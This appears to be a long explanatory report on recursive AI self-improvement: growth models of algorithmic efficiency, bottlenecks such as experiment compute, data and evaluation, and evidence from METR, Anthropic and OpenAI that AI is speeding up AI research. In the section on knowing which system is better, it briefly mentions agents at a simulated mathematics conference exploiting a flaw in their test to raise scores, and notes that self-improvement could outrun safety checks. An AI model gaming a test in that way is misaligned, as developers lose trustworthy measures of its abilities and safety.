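The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the most important unknown. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest. Learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

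Published estimates vary enormously. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and if research effort triples each year, as they assume, each implies a different r:

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first, longest phase of training), small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
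| All of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

The lowest figure implies that progress would fade quickly, and the highest implies a faster explosion than most of the models above.

Another limitation of these estimates is that they concern the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, while the number of AI researchers depends on the computation needed to run one. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that, and no one knows whether r is the same for training efficiency and running efficiency.

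Research effort is somewhat better known. The number of staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. But companies don't publish what they spend on running AI systems that do research, and that spending has started to matter. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

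Little is known about how many extra copies of an AI researcher would match a given improvement in its ability. Older data imply that a one-point gain on the capabilities index is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, even at the top of that range, progress becomes self-sustaining only if more than half of all research spending goes to running AI researchers.

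Companies could easily measure generation times, and Ord suggests requiring them to report how long each phase of training takes. It is harder to predict how short a generation could eventually become. Rewriting an agent's instructions takes seconds, while designing a new way to print chips takes decades, but the quick self-improvement loops probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

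The last question is how far efficiency can rise before it hits a limit. The research group Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency can rise by another 6 to 16 factors of ten once AI can do all AI research. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, or 20 to 53 doublings. In the example with r = 1.5 and no minimum generation time, the 33 doublings between the two limits take less than three weeks. If each doubling takes at least three months, they take about eight years. With r = 0.8, even the lower limit is 164 years away, so it hardly matters where the upper one is.

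## What could slow or stop self-improvement

The only limit on research in the growth equation is that new ideas get harder to find. Real research also needs chips for experiments, training data, time to finish training runs and a way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. If any of these stays scarce while AI labour multiplies, progress could slow even with r above 1.

### Computation for experiments

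To test a new training method, a researcher has to train a model with it, which takes chips that other researchers also want. A million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for chips, unless extra thinking can make up for the experiments they can't run.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. A farmer can spray weeds with herbicide or pay people to pull them up, so herbicide and labour are substitutes. Taxis and drivers are complements, because a firm with ten taxis gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift.

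The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of inputs falls between these cases. It is 0 for perfect complements, and above 1 the inputs count as substitutes. Suppose labour and computation carry equal weight in research, and AI multiplies the labour a thousandfold while computation stays fixed. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, it nearly doubles, and adding more labour could never raise it past double.

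Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's computation per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computation. If computation and labour are easy to swap, a company should respond by buying far more computation per employee.

The answer depends on what counts as the second input. If it is raw computation, σ is estimated at 2.58, so a tenfold rise in wages relative to the price of computation would lead a company to use about 380 times as much computation per employee. If it is the number of experiments a company can run on models close in size to its largest, σ is estimated at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

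Both results come from the same history. Computation got much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do with a substitute. But the largest training runs grew faster than prices fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to an employee. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as a taxi firm would have to spend more on cars if cars became more expensive.

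If σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion is possible as long as returns to research effort are high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data but fails a check. If raw computation were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the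 answer.

A lot depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that low-compute experiments may reveal little about what works at larger scales. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. AI researchers would have to get better at extrapolating from small experiments, or at choosing which ones to run.

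*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks, with at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 matched this baseline with less than half the experiment compute, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human run.

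A company whose AI researchers had this skill could get as much from its existing chips as human experts would get from 2.3 times as many. The multiplier of the best models has also doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. This is the most direct evidence that better judgement can replace computation. But Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final performance, which has kept doubling every 14.6 months. Each run was also limited to 40 hours on one H100 processor, so the test can't show whether the savings in computation carry over to frontier experiments.

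This uncertainty also affects the estimates of how likely an explosion is. Tadepalli's simulations, for example, leave out shortages of both experiment and training compute.

### Work that AI can't speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 days of the work. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if that part took no time, the other 10 days would remain, so the total speed-up can't exceed tenfold.

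The usual reply is that AI may take over more of the remaining work. If it learns to do half of the last 10 days' work, the limit rises to twentyfold, and if only 1% of the original work is left, the limit is a hundredfold. The limit is also higher if plentiful AI work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce human work on the rest. Tadepalli's limit for 90% automation was about 370-fold because the model allows for this. Without any such compensation, the limit would be tenfold.

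Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that fast enough automation could overcome these bottlenecks, at least when AI improves both hardware and software. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

A commonly suggested bottleneck is research taste, the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. TasteVal tests only part of this, because it gives the model a research problem. Models do worse when they have to pick the direction themselves. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

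That comparison could penalise a model for having a good idea that no human had. But when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, they gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a recent paper on language processing, then each proposed five cheap follow-up experiments and chose one. There was no evidence that the chosen experiment was better than the one the agent had proposed first.

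The same split appears in social science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with a leading political scientist's published work. The models were better at designing studies, but they usually didn't propose better research questions. If that continues, people might keep choosing the questions while AI does nearly everything else. Choosing takes few hours, but as in the example above, even 1% of the work left to people would cap the speed-up at a hundredfold.

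### Waiting for training runs and experiments

Some steps take a fixed time no matter how clever the researchers are. If each new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, there can be at most four generations a year.

If training becomes three times as efficient, a developer can produce an equally good model in one month instead of three. But the developer could still train for three months and get a better model, and competition has tended to favour that choice. Adding chips can also shorten training, but each addition helps less, because the chips have to exchange data and, as Genewein and colleagues point out, this traffic can come to take up most of the time.

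Improving an existing model between training runs also helps, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either this or more efficient training can achieve.

Physical experiments are harder to hurry. Chemical reactions proceed at their own rates, heavy objects take time to move, and a simulation can't replace an experiment on a new organism if nobody can simulate the organism precisely enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a simple way to model research that needs both thinking and physical work:

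research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

Here C is the amount of thinking and P is the amount of physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. With P fixed, a thousandfold increase in thinking raises research effort about 126-fold (1000^0.7).

This formula sets no limit on how much more thinking can help, so it leaves out the strictest version of the objection, in which a drug trial takes five years however many researchers are reading the results. A share of spending is also weak evidence of what would happen if one input changed a thousandfold. Software research depends much less on physical work, so this obstacle matters less for the software loop than for new chips or for what a superintelligence could do in the world.

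### Limited data

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and the largest training runs already use much of it. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Demonstrations by human experts are another source of training data, but people may struggle to demonstrate a task to a system that does it better than they do.

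Developers increasingly train models on data that models produce themselves, using a check to separate good attempts from bad ones. Genewein and colleagues suggest that people's everyday use of AI systems could supply such data on a large scale, with each system training on its predecessor's best answers. Simulated worlds can also supply data, and where good simulators exist, more computing power produces more of it.

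Models may also be able to learn more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress consists of getting more out of each piece of data. If so, research to improve algorithms would also ease the data shortage.

A data shortage looks unlikely to stop AI systems from getting better at programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It could still cause fields that depend on slow or expensive observations to fall behind.

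### Knowing which system is better

A self-improvement loop has to choose between candidate successors, and if it chooses badly, the next generation may be no better than the last. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

Models soon get nearly full marks on a fixed test, after which it can't distinguish a good model from a better one. A system under strong pressure to raise its score may also find a flaw in the test, as the agents at the simulated mathematics conference did. Testing gets even harder above human level, because people can no longer supply the correct answers.

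In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can replace human judgement in choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals, a task with no answer key. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored them at least two points apart.

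Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researcher's preference on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree on 77%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely above chance, and no other model was clearly above chance. Fable 5 did about as well, at 58%, when it scored each proposal separately instead of comparing the two.

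Some of the errors were systematic. The models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated confidence by up to 25 points.

The human judgements were unreliable too, with the researchers agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to judge the proposals carefully. More time does seem to help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

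A weak signal tends to slow a loop rather than stop it. Suppose that each correct choice moves research one step forward and each wrong choice moves it one step back. A judge that is right 77% of the time gains an average of 0.54 steps per choice, while one that is right 60% of the time gains 0.2 and so needs about 2.7 times as many choices to get as far. If the weaker judge's errors were random, adding more judges would help, since a majority vote of eleven independent judges with 60% accuracy would be right about 75% of the time. But copies of one model aren't independent and would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

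In *"Unverifiable" Tasks Won't Stop AI Progress*, Todd (2026) objects that people confuse AI being worse at hard-to-check tasks with AI not improving at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on such tasks. One of his examples is a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, which both experts and models score. If the trend since 2023 continues, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. This is a good reply to the claim that AI can't learn judgement, but it is less helpful above the human level, because success is measured against the experts' scores.

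Developers have two broad ways to test a system that has surpassed human experts. They could have AI systems set problems for one another, or they could judge the system by open-ended results such as scientific discoveries. Discoveries are harder to fake but don't come often enough to guide each small change to the system.

The loop may not need a solution to the general problem, because much of AI research is easier to judge. For example, a measurement can show whether a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation. Models do much better on TasteVal, which tests whether experiments led to better results, than on TASTE, which tests agreement with opinions. Safety research often has no such measurement, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. Self-improvement could therefore continue without any reliable check on whether the new systems are safe.

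### Forming new concepts

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind has proposed that computation alone can't discover a fundamentally new concept, a limit that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. In his view, such a discovery takes an agent who experiences the physical world and connects it with symbols. People arrived at concepts such as force by observing the world and testing ideas over many centuries. Language models learned those concepts from what people wrote. By this argument, a model may combine human concepts faster and more thoroughly than any person, but it wouldn't produce fundamentally new ones.

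If he is right, a single AI system might level off near human ability. Genewein and colleagues think a large group of such systems could still become superintelligent. AI systems might have to learn new concepts directly from sensors and experiments, and their progress would then depend on the pace of physical science.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested a test of this kind of limit, according to a report in *The Free Press Journal* in October 2026. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. By then Einstein had published special relativity and worked out that gravity should bend light, but he had not yet described gravity as the curvature of space and time. The system would have to develop that idea itself from what was already known.

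Success would be strong evidence against the barrier if the training data contained no later text. Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so the system might fail because it had learned too little in general.

Some evidence suggests that models can work out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules players have to discover. When it came out, every leading model scored below 1%. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI. Still, people designed the games and can solve all of them, so the rules presumably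 use concepts that people already have.

The AI proofs of 2026 are a stronger challenge. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's models also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions.

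The models can't have copied the Unique Games proof from their training data, since nobody had found one before. Most human mathematics rearranges older mathematics, and even Newton's concept of force drew on earlier work on motion. A defender of the barrier could say that the proof does only that too, but if every new idea counts as a recombination when a machine produces it, no result could ever count against the barrier.

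Lerchner's claim about the physical world is harder to refute with mathematics. A proof starts from definitions that are already symbols, and a computer can check every step without observing anything. A physicist has to decide which features of the world to represent with symbols and then find out whether that choice leads to correct predictions, and the proofs don't test that ability.

AI systems that invent new mathematics may still make this barrier less of an obstacle. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it to describe gravity. An AI system could supply concepts of this kind, and experiments would then show which ones fit the world. Also, what matters most for self-improvement is programs and training runs, which an AI system can observe and alter directly. The barrier therefore seems more likely to limit what AI discovers in physics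 or biology than to stop AI from improving AI.

### Deliberate slowdown

People could also choose to slow down. A serious accident, public anger or a new law might lead governments to cap how much AI capabilities can rise in a given period, an option that Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for legislation to control the pace of frontier AI development and has described steps his company has taken on its own. Competition between companies and countries discourages slowing down, and a cap in one country might just move the research elsewhere.

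### How directly researchers have tested each obstacle

From most to least directly tested, the obstacles rank roughly as follows:

1. The evaluation problem. Researchers have given models real judgements to make and scored the results, although they haven't shown that poor judgement makes a self-improvement loop stall.
2. Experiment compute. There are figures from actual companies and a small controlled test of how much computation good judgement saves. Companies could learn much more by giving similar research teams different amounts of computation.
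3. Limited data. Training on checked answers clearly works in some fields, but the date when text runs short is a forecast.
4. Hard-to-automate tasks. Tests of research taste cover one candidate, while the effect on the whole research process comes from models.
5. The abstraction barrier. Games and proofs test related abilities, and the 1911 experiment would come closer.
6. Fixed-time processes. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these would hold back progress, even though companies know exactly how long their training runs take.
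7. Deliberate slowdown. This depends on political choices that no experiment can settle in advance.

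## How far AI has sped up AI research so far

AI progress seems to have sped up despite these obstacles at Anthropic, the company with the best public evidence. Most of that evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team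 didn't try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

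The real uncertainty is wider than this interval, which covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of question difficulty. Results from other ways of doing the analysis range from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried for task difficulty fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

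When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 is presumably the misleading figure.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the cause. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they try far more ideas.

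Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

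METR isn't fully independent either. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### Which way the company's interests point

Anthropic may be exaggerating. Tom's Hardware points out that an earlier set of the company's figures was unaudited and came out days after it had filed to go public, when investors would like to hear that its models are helping to build better ones.

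But Anthropic also has a reason to report a low number. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting it. Capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing AI research. In August the company told the public that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that report.

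In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Commercial interest could bias the company's numbers in either direction, so it is more a reason to distrust their precision than to lower them.

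The result also surprised people with no stake in it. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### From twice the progress to ten times the researcher

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that speedup at roughly tenfold.

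Because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, better algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. By DeepMind's estimates, hardware and spending add about 1.9 doublings of effective compute a year and algorithms add 1.6, for a total of 3.5. Doubling the pace means 7 doublings a year. If hardware and spending still add 1.9, algorithms have to add 5.1, which is 3.2 times as many as before. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

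Estimates of how much AI has sped up AI research depend on how much of past progress came from algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates have typically been too high. If he is right, algorithmic progress has to speed up less to double the overall rate of progress, so a doubling implies a smaller speed-up of researchers.

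Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in the search for better algorithms, so that research output is the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If compute grows as before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so going 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The table applies these two steps to different shares of past progress. The last column uses a smaller speed-up of 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes that much of the doubling to AI, based on METR's estimates.

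| Algorithms' share of past doublings | Speed-up of algorithmic progress needed for twice the overall pace | Labour speed-up needed | Labour speed-up needed for 1.7 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (DeepMind's figures) | 3.2 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 | 5.8 |
| 67% | 2.5 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips was enough to offset this. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. After several months, the labour speed-up has to be above the initial 4 to 9. Cotra settles on about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

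She has good reason to hedge, because the estimate depends heavily on when the acceleration from AI began, and METR's public evidence doesn't establish that. Suppose that r (the returns to research effort) is 1.5, λ is 1 and algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year. To sustain 2.5 times that pace, AI's boost to labour would have to grow ninefold a year. A boost of 6.3 at the start would need to reach about 11 after three months and 19 after six.

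Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up in this sense to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. That is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring any number of people.

The equal weighting of labour and experiments looks like the weakest assumption. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5 instead of 1, extra labour can at most double research effort, and no speed-up of researchers would be enough. So if METR's doubling is real, either labour can substitute for experiments better than Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate suggests, or AI is also helping researchers choose better experiments. If the doubling is partly an artefact, the inferred labour speed-up is much smaller. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 and an equal split between algorithms and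 compute, the first two steps give only about 3.

Cotra notes that a tenfold speedup is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. The agreement is only weak support for the figure, because staff voted by clicking emoji and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

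### What the companies count

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, and that the amount of code each engineer contributes per day had risen more than 45-fold since 2024 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

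Tom's Hardware mentions a recurring internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These results are better evidence of skill than a count of lines of code, but they cover one narrow kind of task with an obvious measure of success.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announces that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

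In *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, 龙 reports the numbers behind the announcement for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Until June, the agents in OpenAI's research division worked fewer total hours than the people did. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth over $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI also had far more computing power by then, so it doesn't credit the whole increase to agents. Deciding what to work on, and whether to continue or stop, made up only a small share of what the agents wrote.

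These numbers mostly measure activity. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full working day to the total. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind the numbers because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### Why code and self-reports mislead

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR and notes that some colleagues disagree, calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time programming, and programming and everything else matter equally, eight times as much code would make a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

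The productivity gain hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers will have moved much of their time from programming to other work, so they must be writing code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much, and their productivity rises 2.7-fold. If they are easy to substitute, researchers will be programming most of the day, so they need only a fivefold speed-up per hour to produce that much code, and their productivity rises 2.9-fold.

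This result holds only when code per engineer is near eight times the old level. With the later figure of 45, the same equations give answers from 3.7 to 12. The later figure is also doubtful in itself, because code per engineer rose from about 8 times the old level to over 45 times between one quarter and the next, and it's hard to believe that research output rose nearly sixfold along with it.

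Kwa gives several reasons why more code may not mean more research. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool at METR that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project. Allowing for these effects, Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5-fold from coding agents alone. Research also needs computation, so under weights Greenblatt has proposed, even a 2.8-fold gain would speed up research overall only about 1.8-fold.

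METR's *Notes* report that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard set of tests. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and found that the tools increased coding productivity but that the firms' output didn't increase as much. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

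People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and could use AI for some tasks but not others. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but thought it had made them about 20% faster (METR, 2025).

That trial is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, and METR has struggled to repeat it. In August 2025 it started a new experiment with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues considered the data unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Many developers had declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour,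 and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

Researchers rely on surveys because there is no clean trial. METR (2026) calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. METR reviewed a February survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

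Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a later survey, which met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim would mean Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its employees instead did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The post calls this very unlikely.

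### A single jump or a compounding one

METR's estimate compares two periods, before and after October 2025, so it can't show whether the pace is still rising. A company could get a one-time boost from a new training method or from adopting good coding agents. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An invention like that can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

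Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's unreleased models weaken that argument, because they continue the steeper trend and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But progress could settle at a faster, steady pace without compounding, and Cotra's headline claim, that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, holds only if the acceleration compounds.

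The pace of progress over the next year or so, after allowing for any change in the growth of training compute, would distinguish a compounding speed-up from a single boost. If the speed-up compounds, scores should rise at perhaps three times the old rate, then four, with each increase coming sooner. If AI gave research only a single boost, the pace should drift back towards the old rate as ideas get harder to find. A pace that stays at double the old rate would be an in-between result. By Cotra's reasoning, AI's help would have to keep growing to sustain that pace, but only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

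A rise from 1.9 to 2.5 would be indistinguishable from noise when the interval is as wide as 1.5 to 2.8. Measurement is not getting easier, either. METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure even in public models.

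Companies could test this more directly by giving similar research teams the same number of chips but different generations of AI, and recording how quickly each team reduces the computation needed for a given level of performance. Compounding would be more likely if each generation sped up the work by at least as much as the one before.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the period in which METR found the acceleration. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which models first get very good at programming and then take over more and more of the research.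 Their predictions about what would happen next diverged. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

It isn't clear who has the better view, because company researchers see unreleased models but also work for firms that depend on optimism about AI. The sample is a poor guide to the whole field, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited through publications on self-improvement and asked early participants to suggest others. Seventeen of the researchers predicted that companies would increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves. That looks right so far, since the strongest evidence of acceleration at Anthropic now comes from models that outsiders can't use.

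Forecasts of what comes next differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecast within days of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose AI with no human researchers over a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

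The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

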